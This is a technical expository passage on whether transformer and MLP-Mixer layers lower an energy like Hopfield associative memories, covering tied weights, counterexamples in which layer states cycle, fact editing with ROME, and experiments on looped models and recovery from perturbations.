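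The exceptions come from neurons whose incoming weights do lie along the same line. GELU(x) equals xP(x), where P is the normal probability introduced earlier, and P(x) + P(−x) = 1. Therefore

GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x

ReLU satisfies the same identity, so a pair of neurons with incoming weights a and −a and outgoing weights b and −b contributes b(a·g), which is linear in g. For linear contributions, only the sum of their matrices has to be symmetric. Suppose one pair responds to g₁ and adds to the second coordinate, while another responds to g₂ and adds to the first. Together they give Δ = (g₂, g₁), which comes from the energy −g₁g₂, although every neuron's outgoing weights are perpendicular to its incoming ones. So tied weights are sufficient for an energy but not necessary.

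### A layer that turns forever

Reversing the sign of one pair in this example gives Δ = (−g₂, g₁), which is g rotated by 90°. This change is enough to test the suggestion in *A remark on a paper of Krotov and Hopfield* (Tang and Kopp, 2021) that one can drop the symmetry assumption for model C. Dropping it would make the match with a Mixer exact, but Tang and Kopp leave the derivation to future work.

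The following counterexample uses a layer with three visible neurons and six GELU hidden neurons. Three hidden neurons receive g₁, g₂ and g₃, and the other three receive −g₁, −g₂ and −g₃. The outgoing weights are the columns of R for the first three and of −R for the others, where

Rg = (g₃ − g₂, g₁ − g₃, g₂ − g₁)/√3

R turns any mean-zero vector by 90° within the plane of mean-zero vectors. By the GELU identity, the whole layer computes

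v′ = v + Rg

In continuous time without decay, the push Rg is always perpendicular to the centred state. The centred state therefore keeps a constant length r, and its direction completes a lap every 2πrτ_v. The mean does not change either, so v returns to its starting point after one lap. An energy that depends only on v must then return to its starting value, so it cannot fall throughout the lap.

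With full steps, each update adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the centred state. The state's length grows from 1 to √2, √3, 2 and so on, and its direction turns by 45°, 35°, 30° and then by smaller and smaller angles. The sum of these angles grows without bound, so the normalised state never stops circling. It completes its first lap at update 17 and its second at update 54.

Since v now spirals outwards, some functions of v do fall with every full step. One is the negative of the centred state's length, but it does not depend on the state's direction, which is all that the hidden neurons receive. No function of the normalised state g falls with every full step. Depending on its length, a state can turn by any angle between 0° and 90° in one update, so a series of updates can lead from any direction to any other and back again. A function of g that never rises must therefore be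 constant.

Replacing ξᵀ with W₂ in the equations of motion, as Tang and Kopp suggest, thus reproduces a channel-mixing layer with free weights, but the layer's update no longer follows from the energy function. Model C's null directions allow extra terms along v and the vector of ones, but these cannot produce Rg, which is perpendicular to both. If the outgoing weights were tied to the same incoming weights, the layer would compute v′ = v + g, which lengthens the centred state without changing its direction.

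Token mixing can also produce endless cycles. Suppose the first of two patches receives minus the normalised second patch, and the second receives the normalised first. If they start at right angles with equal lengths, both rotate in the same direction forever in continuous time. The earlier example with three patterns and permuted values shows that attention can cycle too. Masumura and Taki hoped for an energy that covers their attention layers without tied weights, but these cycles show that no non-constant energy can cover every choice of weights, though particular choices may still have one.

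### Untied layers that settle

A state can still settle when a layer adds a small amount of rotation. Suppose a layer in a plane multiplies g by 3 along a stored direction and by 1 at right angles to it, and adds κ times the 90° rotation of g. When κ = 0, the weights can be tied, and the state turns towards the stored direction or its opposite. When κ is between 0 and 1, the layer fails the Jacobian test, but the state still settles. At κ = 0.5, it settles 15° away from the stored direction. When κ is above 1, the state circles forever.

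At κ = 0.5, the energy of the tied layer no longer always falls. It rises from −1.5 to −1.43 when a state starts exactly on the stored direction and moves away from it. Another energy does work. Any state can be written as p times a unit vector at 15° plus q times a unit vector at 75°. Each update preserves the directions of both vectors and multiplies p by a larger factor than q, so −p²/(p² + q²) falls until the state lies on the line through one of these vectors.

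The Jacobian test thus rules out only an energy whose slope is exactly the update. A system that fails it can still have another function that decreases along its paths. For example, the spiral (−x + y, −x − y) failed the test earlier, but ½(x² + y²) changes along its paths at the rate −(x² + y²), so it falls everywhere except at the origin.

A theorem extends this to any continuous flow with a strict Lyapunov function, meaning one that falls along every path except at resting points. In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function*, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved that, away from the resting points, such a flow is steepest descent on that function if distances are measured suitably. The proof constructs a suitable distance. In a later version, *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta splits each small movement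 into a part along the flow and a part that leaves the function unchanged, defines the two parts to be perpendicular, and scales the first to match the rate of descent. Many different distances make the flow steepest descent. For the spiral, none of them extends smoothly to the resting point, because paths there wind around it.

Requiring only that a function never rise is weaker still. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* writes flows that meet this requirement as a matrix times the function's gradient. If the matrix is antisymmetric, the function stays constant. The rotation belongs to this class because it conserves the length of the centred state.

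Knowing that a layer has an energy therefore tells us that its states cannot cycle, but little else. The Krotov–Hopfield energy is more informative because we can write it down from the weights without running the network, and its minima lie near the stored patterns when those patterns are well separated. A layer whose weights are not tied loses these properties, even if its states still settle.

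### What tying costs an MLP-Mixer

To measure how much symmetric weights reduce accuracy, Karakida and colleagues trained three eight-layer networks from scratch: an ordinary Mixer, their parallel Mixer with free weights, and the parallel Mixer with tied weights. All three used the same training settings, and each accuracy is an average over ten runs.

| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
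|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mixer | 21.2 million | 89.6% | 69.1% |
| Parallel, free weights | 19.6 million | 89.8% | 69.1% |
| Parallel, tied weights | 10.8 million | 77.9% | 53.2% |

Running the two mixing steps in parallel does not lower accuracy, but tying the weights lowers it by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100. The standard deviations are about half a point or less, so these drops are too large to be due to chance.

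Tying also removes almost half of the parameters. To separate the effect of symmetry from that of size, Karakida and colleagues halved the hidden widths of the free model and doubled those of the tied one. The half-width free model reached 87.1%, 9 points above the tied model of about the same size. The double-width tied model reached 79.1%, 11 points below the free model of about the same size. Having fewer parameters therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

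The result does not depend on the parallel design or the unusual normalisation either. Tying the weights lowered the score of an ordinary Mixer from 89.6% to 81.8%, and that of a parallel Mixer with the usual normalisation over channels from 90.7% to 80.9%.

Karakida and colleagues also tested models between the tied and free cases. They wrote each outgoing matrix as the transpose of the incoming one plus a correction, W₂ = W₁ᵀ + W̃, and added λ times the squared size of all corrections to the training loss. At λ = 1 the corrections stayed close to zero and the network performed like the tied model. As λ decreased towards zero, accuracy rose most of the way to that of the free model. A small gap remained even at λ = 0, where the two models can compute the same functions, so it must come from how training proceeds.

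Karakida and colleagues explain the drawback of symmetric weights in terms of memory capacity. They suggest that breaking the symmetry separates the lines of minima in their two-neuron network into distinct memories. But those lines come from a null direction of layer normalisation, which untying the weights cannot remove because the "pseudo-energy" they use for untied weights depends on the same normalised state.

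A simpler explanation is that a tied neuron can only strengthen the feature it detects. Its output, aσ(a·g), is a multiple of a with the same sign as the match a·g, so it cannot add a different feature or remove the one it detected. An image classifier plausibly needs both operations to turn edges and textures into evidence for a class. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but did not test it.

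The tied model did better in one respect. Unlike the free parallel model, it kept its accuracy when only the last layer was repeated after training. Karakida and colleagues take this as a sign that the tied network retrieves stored features. Falling energy alone would also explain it, since repeating a tied layer lengthens the state and changes its direction less and less. The researchers did not examine whether images of different classes settled near different stored patterns.

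Repeating every layer during training improved both parallel models about equally, so a 12-point accuracy gap remained between them.

### Causal Energy Minimization

Language models with differently tied weights lost much less performance. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (CEM) treats each attention layer and each MLP as a descent step on one token's energy, with everything else held fixed.

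For attention, a gradient step on the energy given earlier is multi-head attention with two ties between its weights. The keys also serve as the values, because differentiating the logarithm in the energy produces a softmax-weighted average of the keys. The query matrix also serves as the output matrix, because the current token x enters the energy only through its query W_Qᵀx. These ties halve the number of attention weights.

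Most recent language models use a gated MLP, in which each hidden neuron multiplies a nonlinear response by a linear one:

MLP(x) = Σ_μ b_μ (w_μ·x) σ(a_μ·x)

CEM computes the linear factors γ_μ = w_μ·h from the token h that enters the layer and then holds them fixed. The energy is

E(x) = −Σ_μ γ_μ F(a_μ·x), with F′ = σ

A step of size 1 from x = h adds Σ_μ a_μ (w_μ·h) σ(a_μ·h). This is a gated MLP with b_μ = a_μ, meaning its outgoing weights equal the weights inside the nonlinearity. The paper calls the outgoing matrix "down" and the one inside the nonlinearity "up", so up = down. The matrix of the w_μ, which the paper calls the gate, remains free, leaving the MLP with two independent matrices instead of three.

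The experiments used models with 86 to 162 million parameters, trained on SlimPajama, a large collection of web text, books and code. The baselines used the Llama architecture, and each CEM model was trained on as many tokens as its baseline.

- With one step per layer, tied attention raised perplexity only slightly despite having half the weights.
- Tied MLPs of the same width did worse than the baseline's. Widening them until they had as many parameters as the baseline brought consistent but modest improvements, at the price of more computation.
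- Taking two steps in each layer helped both. Tied attention could then outperform the baseline with fewer parameters, while tied MLPs remained slightly behind.
- Models made entirely of two-step CEM layers trained stably and reached perplexities comparable to the baselines'. This also held in a test at 256 million parameters, where the CEM model received two extra layers to offset part of its smaller size.

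The improvement from a second step is specific to these layers. Applying an ordinary MLP twice brought little or no gain, and applying ordinary attention twice could make performance worse. Taking three or more steps brought no consistent further gain, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of training through many steps.

Several of the better CEM models also contain parts that the basic derivation does not require. One is a diagonal matrix added to W_QW_Kᵀ, which was essential for good performance in the ablation. Another is a learned matrix that multiplies the gradient. It is symmetric but not constrained to be positive definite, so in principle it can make a step raise the energy instead of lowering it. This matrix brought only marginal gains.

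A smaller test, on artificial regression problems with ten input variables, isolates the effect of tying the MLP weights. A tied gated MLP with 22,660 parameters matched an untied one with 33,940. Its test error was lower on four of the five problem types and higher on the fifth, but the differences were always smaller than the variation between runs. A second step reduced the average error on all five, by between 1% and 23%.

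### Why the two results may differ

The most important difference is probably that CEM ties fewer weights than its name suggests. A tied Mixer neuron has one weight vector, while a tied gated neuron also has a free vector w_μ that determines how strongly the neuron acts and in which direction. If w_μ·h is negative, the neuron removes the feature it detects. It can also strengthen one feature depending on the presence of another. Tied attention has similar freedom, since W_Q and W_K are still separate matrices and a token can receive W_Q W_Kᵀh_j, which may be very different from h_j.

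This freedom comes at the expense of the guarantee. CEM's energy depends on factors that the next layer computes afresh, so descending it once says nothing about repeated application of the whole layer. Four tied gated neurons are in fact enough to make a state circle. In a plane, let e be a unit vector and e⊥ the same vector turned anticlockwise by 90°. Give one neuron a = b = e and w = −e⊥, and give another the same three vectors with opposite signs. Together they contribute

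−e (e⊥·g) [σ(e·g) + σ(−e·g)]

For GELU and for SiLU, the similar function that CEM uses, the bracket is never negative. This push turns g anticlockwise unless g lies along e or e⊥, where it does not turn g. A second pair, built in the same way from a vector at 45° to e, turns g anticlockwise there. With both pairs, the normalised state circles forever, although all four neurons satisfy up = down.

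NRGPT, the language model with an energy for each token, fits this account. Its energy does not hold a gate fixed, and its perplexity was about 5 higher than that of an ordinary block repeated the same number of times. Requiring an energy defined on the live state seems to hurt performance more than sharing matrices does.

Other differences could also matter. In a Mixer, tied token mixing forces a fixed, nearly two-way influence between patches, while CEM's attention computes its weights from the content and passes information only forwards. The tied Mixers were trained to classify small images, with 300 passes through 50,000 examples, whereas the CEM models predicted text. Accuracy and perplexity are also different scales, so a rise in perplexity cannot be converted into points of accuracy. Tying a gated MLP inside a Mixer, or an ungated one inside a language model, would show how much of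 the difference is due to the gate.

### How symmetric trained weights are

Training can produce near-symmetry without a symmetry constraint. Im and colleagues trained autoencoders with separate incoming and outgoing weights to reconstruct handwritten digits through a hidden layer. They measured what share of the Jacobian's squared size belongs to its symmetric part. This share is about 50% for a random matrix and 100% for a symmetric one. After training, it was 95.9% with ReLU and 95.1% with a sigmoid, and it rose to about 99% when they fixed the lengths of the weight vectors.

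Symmetric weights may suit reconstruction because a network that removes small amounts of noise well moves its input towards more probable data, approximately along the gradient of the log probability, and the Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric. This reason doesn't apply to classification or text prediction, which is consistent with Karakida and colleagues' suggestion that tied Mixers may be better suited to tasks such as denoising.

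For transformers, the most extensive measurements concern M = W_QW_Kᵀ, the matrix that determines how strongly one token attends to another. Its symmetry is a different condition from CEM's ties, but it matters when all tokens move at once. Suppose that M is symmetric, that there is one head with CEM's ties, and that every token attends to every token. Then consider

E = −(1/2β) Σ_A Σ_C exp(β g_A·Mg_C)

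The gradient of this energy with respect to token A is −Σ_C exp(β g_A·Mg_C) Mg_C. Attention adds the negative of this gradient to token A, divided by the softmax denominator. Every token therefore moves downhill on the same energy at its own speed, and in continuous time the energy never rises. This is steepest descent under a different metric, as in the theorem above. The argument fails with several heads, because each head has its own denominators, and with a causal mask, because later tokens then do not influence earlier ones.

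Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, scored the symmetry of M in dozens of trained models. Their stated scale runs from −1 for an antisymmetric matrix through 0 for a random one to 1 for a symmetric one. Their printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which would double this range. If the calculations included it, the scores should be halved. The table gives the median score over layers.

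| Model | Training task | Symmetry score |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | Fill in masked tokens | 0.72 |
| BERT-base | Fill in masked tokens | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-base | Fill in masked tokens | 0.49 |
| ModernBERT-base | Fill in masked tokens | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Predict the next token | 0.15 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Predict the next token | 0.17 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Predict the next token | 0.02 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Predict the next token | 0.00 |
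| Mistral-7B | Predict the next token | 0.00 |

Saponati and colleagues trace the difference to the training task. When token i helps predict token j, training adds a multiple of x_jx_iᵀ to M. If j also helps predict i, training adds a multiple of the transpose. If the two multiples are similar, their sum is nearly symmetric. A model that predicts the next token uses each pair in only one direction. A model that fills in masked tokens uses both directions of a pair only when both tokens are masked, which may be why even BERT is far from fully symmetric.

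The scores near zero call for some caution because the LLaMA2-70B, LLaMA3 and Mistral models all use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys. LLaMA2-13B does not, so the drop from 0.17 to 0.02 within the LLaMA2 family may reflect this design, or how its matrices are combined into M, more than the training task.

Symmetry can also help as a starting point. Saponati and colleagues trained BERT-style models that started with W_K equal to W_Q but let the two diverge during training. A 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia ended with a loss of 0.247 instead of 0.256, and it reached the ordinary model's final loss in 20% fewer epochs. On a smaller dataset of online comments, the symmetric start gave a slightly higher loss, 1.430 against 1.419. The matrices lost some of their symmetry during training but stayed more symmetric than those that started at random. In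 the tied Mixer, by contrast, the weights had to stay symmetric throughout training.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the weight vectors of individual neurons in 12 language models with gated MLPs, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. If no factor is held fixed, the Jacobian test requires a gated neuron's three vectors a_μ, w_μ and b_μ to lie along the same line. Many neurons clearly fail this test because their two incoming vectors are approximately perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons check for one concept in two different ways.

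The outgoing vectors are nevertheless related to the incoming ones. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_μ and b_μ is positive in the early and middle layers, so neurons there tend to strengthen what they detect, as a memory with tied weights would. The median is negative in the late layers, where neurons tend to remove what they detect. A Mixer neuron with tied weights cannot do this. In an energy function, a neuron that removes what it detects would correspond to a pattern that repels the state.

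## Whether trained networks behave like associative memories

There is no proof that the untied layers of ordinary Mixers and transformers lower an energy, but they might still work by recalling stored patterns. Only measurements of trained networks can show whether they do, and the associative-memory interpretation must yield predictions that those measurements could contradict.

The theory suggests five:

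- An energy falls from layer to layer.
- If a layer or block runs repeatedly, its state settles.
- The network removes small corruptions of its internal state.
- The recalled patterns are readable, either in the weights or, for attention, in the tokens of the current input.
- A network with too many patterns produces false memories that blend several real ones.

The evidence is hard to interpret because researchers use the word "memory" for two different mechanisms.

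### Attractor networks and key–value tables

An attractor network returns the stored pattern that its input most resembles. A key–value table returns the value paired with the key that the input matches, and that value may look nothing like the key. Given the misspelt cue "Frnace", an attractor network would return "France", while a table of capitals would return "Paris". Papers on factual recall often call key–value tables associative memories too.

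An MLP can implement a key–value table in one pass. Take perpendicular keys k_μ of length 1 and any values u_μ, and set

MLP(x) = Σ_μ 2u_μ ReLU(k_μ·x − ½)

For x = k₁, the first hidden neuron outputs ½, the others output 0, and the result is u₁. If noise lowers the match with k₁ to 0.9 and raises the match with k₂ to 0.2, the result is 0.8u₁, which has the same direction as u₁. The values are chosen independently of the keys, so the weights are not tied. The network also need not have an energy that decreases with each update. For example, if u₁ = k₂, u₂ = k₃ and u₃ = k₁, repeatedly feeding the output back in cycles through the three keys forever.

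*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a similar construction works for facts with three parts, such as France, capital and Paris. For every stored fact, when the MLP receives the sum of the vectors for any two parts, its highest-scoring output is the third part. The MLP uses three hidden neurons for each pair of subject and answer, so 100 subjects and 50 answers would require 15,000 neurons. The hidden layer's input and output matrices are separate.

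The two mechanisms agree on some of the five predictions and differ on others.

| Prediction | Attractor network | Key–value table |
|---|---|---|
| An energy falls from layer to layer | Yes, if the layers share an energy | No reason to expect it |
| A repeated layer settles | Yes | Not in general |
| Small corruptions disappear | Yes | Yes, in the returned value |
| Stored items are readable | Yes, as patterns | Yes, as pairs |
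| Overload causes blends | Yes, as false stable states | Yes, but they need not be stable |

Readable weights and robustness to noise therefore fit either mechanism.

### What the weights of an MLP contain

In 2021, Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy proposed that the MLPs of a transformer are key–value memories, where the keys are the rows of the first matrix and the values are the columns of the second. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li et al., 2026), a survey of memory in language models, summarises the evidence that each key correlates with text patterns people can interpret, and that each value corresponds to a distribution over output tokens.

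Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled hidden neurons from each layer, collected the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and asked people what the passages had in common. The annotators found at least one shared pattern for every sampled neuron. Passages for lower-layer neurons often shared wording, such as the same final word, while those for upper-layer neurons more often shared a topic.

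The weights are thus readable, but the layers rarely returned a single stored item. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 hidden neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's combined output favoured a token that none of the individual values favoured. The layer therefore computed a blend, much as Krotov and Hopfield's digit classifier did when its energy was not steep. According to Jia and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhong and others relates this blending to the activation function, suggesting that ReLU matches keys less precisely than an exponential function would, so several unrelated facts can share a key.

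*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how such a layer could store a fact. One hidden neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and a large weight in the second matrix connects it to an output feature for "in San Francisco". A neuron with tied weights could not store the fact this way.

Recalling a fact also seems to involve several components. Jia and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Geva and others blocked individual sublayers while a model completed factual statements. Early MLPs added information about the subject to the subject's token, then attention in upper layers extracted the requested attribute. In this account, no single layer moves a damaged fact towards a complete one.

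### Editing facts

If a matrix stores facts as pairs, one should be able to change a single fact by changing the matrix. In 2022, Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov developed a method for this called ROME. They treated the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a linear memory whose keys are the hidden layer's activations and whose values are the vectors that the MLP adds to the token. If the keys are the columns of K and the values are the columns of V, then WK ≈ V.

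To insert a new pair k\* and v\*, ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that maps k\* exactly to v\* while changing the other associations as little as possible, in the sense of least squares. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), where C = KKᵀ

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives v\*, as required. If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, the edit does not change the output for keys perpendicular to k\*. In one example, an edit made the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the model then also answered related questions consistently with that location.

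Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt so that the model no longer predicted the correct answer, then restored internal states one at a time from a run without the noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token recovered much of the correct answer's probability. They concluded that these MLPs store the facts.

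In 2023, Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun tested this inference by tracing and editing the same facts. Some layers were much better places to edit than others, but the strength of the tracing effect in a layer barely predicted whether an edit there would succeed. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

This is less surprising given the formula for Ŵ, which can make any matrix map a given k\* to a given v\*, whether or not that matrix stored the original fact. The edit succeeds if later layers pass the new value on to the output. A successful edit therefore shows that a key–value pair can be written into the layer, but it is weak evidence that the layer stored the old one. It is no evidence of attractors, since ROME requires neither tied weights nor an energy function.

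Theoretical work has since focused on the linear model. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies how many facts one matrix can store when the correct output must score higher than many other tokens. This requirement is harder to meet than the one in classical capacity results for single neurons, where each input has only a yes-or-no label.

### How BERT's attention heads average

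For attention, the stored patterns are the other tokens, so they can be read directly. In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues measured whether heads in pre-trained BERT models select individual tokens or average over many. For each head, they found the smallest number k of tokens whose attention weights add up to 0.90, and took the median over many inputs. They then grouped the heads by comparing k with the number of tokens N.

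| Class | Median k | For N = 512 | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | More than N/2 | More than 256 | Lower layers |
| II | N/8 to N/2 | 65 to 256 | Middle layers |
| III | N/32 to N/8 | 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| IV | At most N/32 | At most 16 | Middle layers |

In the Hopfield model, class I corresponds to the fixed point near the overall average, classes II and III to metastable states, and class IV to a small metastable state or a single pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues concluded that BERT's heads operate mostly in metastable states.

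The counts are informative about BERT, but they don't test whether attention behaves like an associative memory, because every possible set of attention weights falls into one of the four classes. They also describe the weights after one update, which may differ greatly from those at a fixed point. Suppose the stored patterns are the numbers 1 and −1, β is 4 and the query is 0.1. The first update puts 69% of the weight on 1 and 31% on −1, so k is 2. Repeating the update moves the state from 0.1 to 0.38, 0.91 and then 0.999, and practically all the weight ends up on 1. Finding out which fixed points BERT's queries lead to would require running the update to convergence, using the keys as values.

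### A trained attention layer that takes one memory step

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained attention on a task that resembles recall (*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*). Each prompt contains clean tokens drawn from a random distribution and one more token from the same distribution with added noise. The network has to estimate the clean version of the noisy token. Every prompt has a new distribution, so the network cannot store the answers in its weights and has to use the context.

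The network is a single attention head with two free matrices, one for comparing tokens and one for the output:

x̂ = W_PV X softmax(XᵀW_KQ x̃)

Here the columns of X are the clean tokens, and x̃ is the noisy one. There is no skip connection, normalisation or MLP.

The best estimate under squared error is the average of all possible clean tokens, weighted by their probability given x̃. If the noise is Gaussian with variance s² in each coordinate, the weight of a clean token x is proportional to exp(−‖x − x̃‖²/2s²). When all clean tokens have the same length, the weight is also proportional to exp(x·x̃/s²). Averaging the context tokens with these weights is softmax attention with β = 1/s². The ideal weight matrices are therefore W_PV = I and W_KQ = I/s², where I is the identity matrix. With these matrices, the estimate approaches the optimum as the context grows.

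Smart and colleagues trained on 800 prompts of 500 clean tokens in 16 dimensions, starting from random weights. In all three tasks, both matrices became close to multiples of the identity, W_PV ≈ αI and W_KQ ≈ βI.

| Clean tokens | Noise variance | Theoretical scales | Learned scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an 8-dimensional subspace | 1 | αβ = 0.333 for linear attention | αβ = 0.327 |
| On a sphere of radius 1 | 0.1 | α = 1, β = 10 | Different values with almost the same error |
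| In eight narrow clusters | 0.1 | α = 1, β = 10 for clusters of zero width | α ≈ 1, β ≈ 5.1 |

Linear attention omits the softmax. For the second and third tasks, a wide range of α and β combinations gives nearly the same error, which is why the learned scales can differ from the theoretical ones.

The trained layer computes x̂ = αX softmax(βXᵀx̃), which is one gradient step of size α from the noisy token on the energy

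E(s) = ‖s‖²/(2α) − (1/β) log Σ_t exp(β x_t·s)

For α = 1, this is the energy of the continuous dense memory whose stored patterns are the context tokens. Training therefore produced the weights for which attention and a memory update have the same formula.

The task favored scaled identity weights. When Smart and colleagues multiplied every token in the prompts by a fixed invertible matrix A but kept the original clean token as the target, the ideal weights became αA⁻¹ and β(AAᵀ)⁻¹, and training converged to these instead. They cite Trockman and Kolter's 2023 observation that some, but not all, heads in large trained transformers also have nearly scaled identity weights.

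### Why one step can beat convergence

A Hopfield network would repeat the update until the estimate stopped changing, which can make denoising worse. In the example with the numbers 1 and −1, suppose the clean value is equally likely to be either and the noise variance is ¼, which gives β = 4. For the query 0.1, the best estimate is 0.38, with an expected squared error of 0.86. Repeating the update moves the estimate to 0.999 and raises the expected error to 1.24, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering 0.

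The first update already uses all the evidence in the query. A second update treats the estimate as a new noisy observation and counts the same evidence again, so the state reflects far more certainty than the query justifies.

With more noise, convergence fails in the opposite way. If the noise variance is 2, β is ½ and the two wells merge, so every query ends at 0. One step from a query of 1 gives 0.46, with an expected error of 0.79, whereas the converged answer has an expected error of 1 and doesn't depend on the query. In Smart and colleagues' example, which has 20 tokens on a circle and strong noise, different queries can end at the same distant minimum after 50 steps.

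Sargolzaei (2026), in *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*, compared a single attention step with attention run to convergence on a task that measures exact recall. The network receives a stored pattern with added noise, and its output is correct if it is closer to that pattern than to any other stored pattern. The versions run to convergence were trained either through 20 repeated steps or with gradients computed directly at the fixed point. The table gives accuracies for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

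| Stored patterns | Chance | One step | Converged, either method | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0% | 71.1% | 25.2% | 80.7% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 53.1% | 12.1% | 68.8% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 46.5% | 6.7% | 58.1% |

Sargolzaei calls this failure structural, because queries in the same region converge to the same fixed point and lose whatever distinguished them. But this loss does not explain scores at chance level. A memory with a separate well for each pattern also discards the differences between queries in the same well, yet it still identifies the pattern. If β is very large, the first update selects the nearest pattern and later updates stay there. If the patterns have equal length, the nearest one is the best possible guess, so such a memory would still score about 58% with 16 patterns after converging.

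The trained versions more likely ended up with a single energy well. Their scores were the same at a higher noise level and for both training methods, as one would expect if every query led to the same output. A β that suits a single step can cause this. At this noise level, the best β for one step is 4. With this β and 16 perpendicular patterns of length 1, a state that starts exactly on a pattern gives it 78% of the weight in the first update, then 59%, 39% and 21%. The state loses the pattern and drifts to the average of all 16, even though the energy falls throughout.

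Sargolzaei's own design uses a different kind of second step, which does help. It applies attention again, with new weight matrices, to the difference between the input and the first result. In small language models trained on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text, this lowered perplexity from 72.2 to 67.9, while an ordinary model with slightly more parameters reached 69.0. The second pass uses information that the first one missed and that repeated recall would discard.

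### Looped language models that settle

Looped language models apply the same block of layers many times, so they can be used to test directly whether the internal state settles under repetition. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far the state after each pass was from the state after 128 passes. The state settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to loop, but kept drifting in Ouro.

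Within a settled block, each layer has its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle on every pass. The attention patterns also settle. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) found the same convergence in Huginn and in four sizes of Parcae, using 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each.

Tokens settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counted a token in Huginn as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per pass. Later tokens could settle before earlier ones, and position correlated only weakly with settling time (0.14). The proof for NRGPT, where each token has its own energy, guarantees only that tokens settle in order from first to last. Huginn has no such energy, and its tokens do not settle in that order.

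Unlike Ouro, the three models that settle use input injection, which means that every pass receives the original input again. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of training, Blayney and colleagues also ran looped networks with random weights. Most of these settled with input injection, and none was stable without it. Settling therefore does not depend on patterns the network has learned.

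For example, the rule s′ = ½s + e, where e is the injected input, settles at 2e from any starting state, and the squared distance from 2e is an energy that falls with every pass. Yet the rule stores nothing. Its endpoint changes smoothly with the input, whereas a memory would bring many different inputs to the same endpoint.

A looped network without input injection would look more like a memory if it settled. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that for almost all choices of weights, the fixed points of such a network are isolated from one another, as the memories of a Hopfield network usually are. If the network's states stay within a bounded region, it has only finitely many fixed points. But Ouro, which has no input injection, does not settle. *AbbIE* (2025) also found that the skip connections inside a repeated block were not enough for convergence, and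 that the network needed another connection between passes.

Blayney and colleagues tested the role of stability more directly by training versions of the smallest Parcae model in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the state each pass carries over. At ρ = 0.25, the model remained stable far beyond the 16 passes used in training. At ρ = 1, its state kept growing, and its perplexity rose when it ran for more passes than in training. This supports the practical argument that networks that settle can run longer without harm, whether or not they recall anything.

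Whether a network settles is also a poor guide to how well it has learned its task. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained 64 looped transformers on two tasks until all of them solved every example of the trained length. On longer examples, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Measurements made after the state had settled could not distinguish the networks that did well on longer examples from those that did badly, because a settled state contains no trace of the steps that led to it.

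The looped models settle more often than not, but it is still untested whether separate groups of inputs converge to shared endpoints, which would identify recall. In ordinary stacks, where each layer has its own weights, repeating a layer is an artificial intervention. In the clearest case, Karakida and colleagues' Mixers, only the tied version tolerated it.

### Corruptions inside the stack

If the layers of an ordinary transformer work like an attractor network, a displaced internal state should return to its usual path. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) tested this by moving a language model's state to various points at a chosen layer and letting the remaining layers run. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered fairly well. Those displaced at the start often ended far from the usual path, and those displaced at layer 31, near the end of the network, recovered even less well.

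Recovery was probably poor at layer 31 because hardly any layers remained to correct the error. The partial recovery in the middle layers could occur without attractors. Every later layer adds a vector to the state, so a fixed displacement becomes a smaller share of the total even if no layer corrects it. This dilution alone would predict the best recovery from displacements at the earliest layers. Recovery was not best there, possibly because an early displacement can also change what all later layers compute.

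A sharper test would be to take the states that two different inputs produce at the same layer and move one gradually towards the other. In a network with attractors, the state would return to its original path if moved less than some distance, and switch to the other path if moved further. Without attractors, the output would change gradually.

Very small disturbances should shrink near an attractor. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found evidence against attractors in the Pythia language models: training makes each layer stretch such disturbances more. The directions that consecutive layers stretch also become less aligned, so the stretching does not simply multiply through the network. These results are compatible with some recovery from large displacements, since a layer can stretch some directions and shrink others.

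Farid also measured how closely the tokens of GPT-2 point in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the value rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the depth of the network, so the layers pulled the tokens together. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 throughout. The untrained network thus behaves more like a system with a single attractor than the trained one does.

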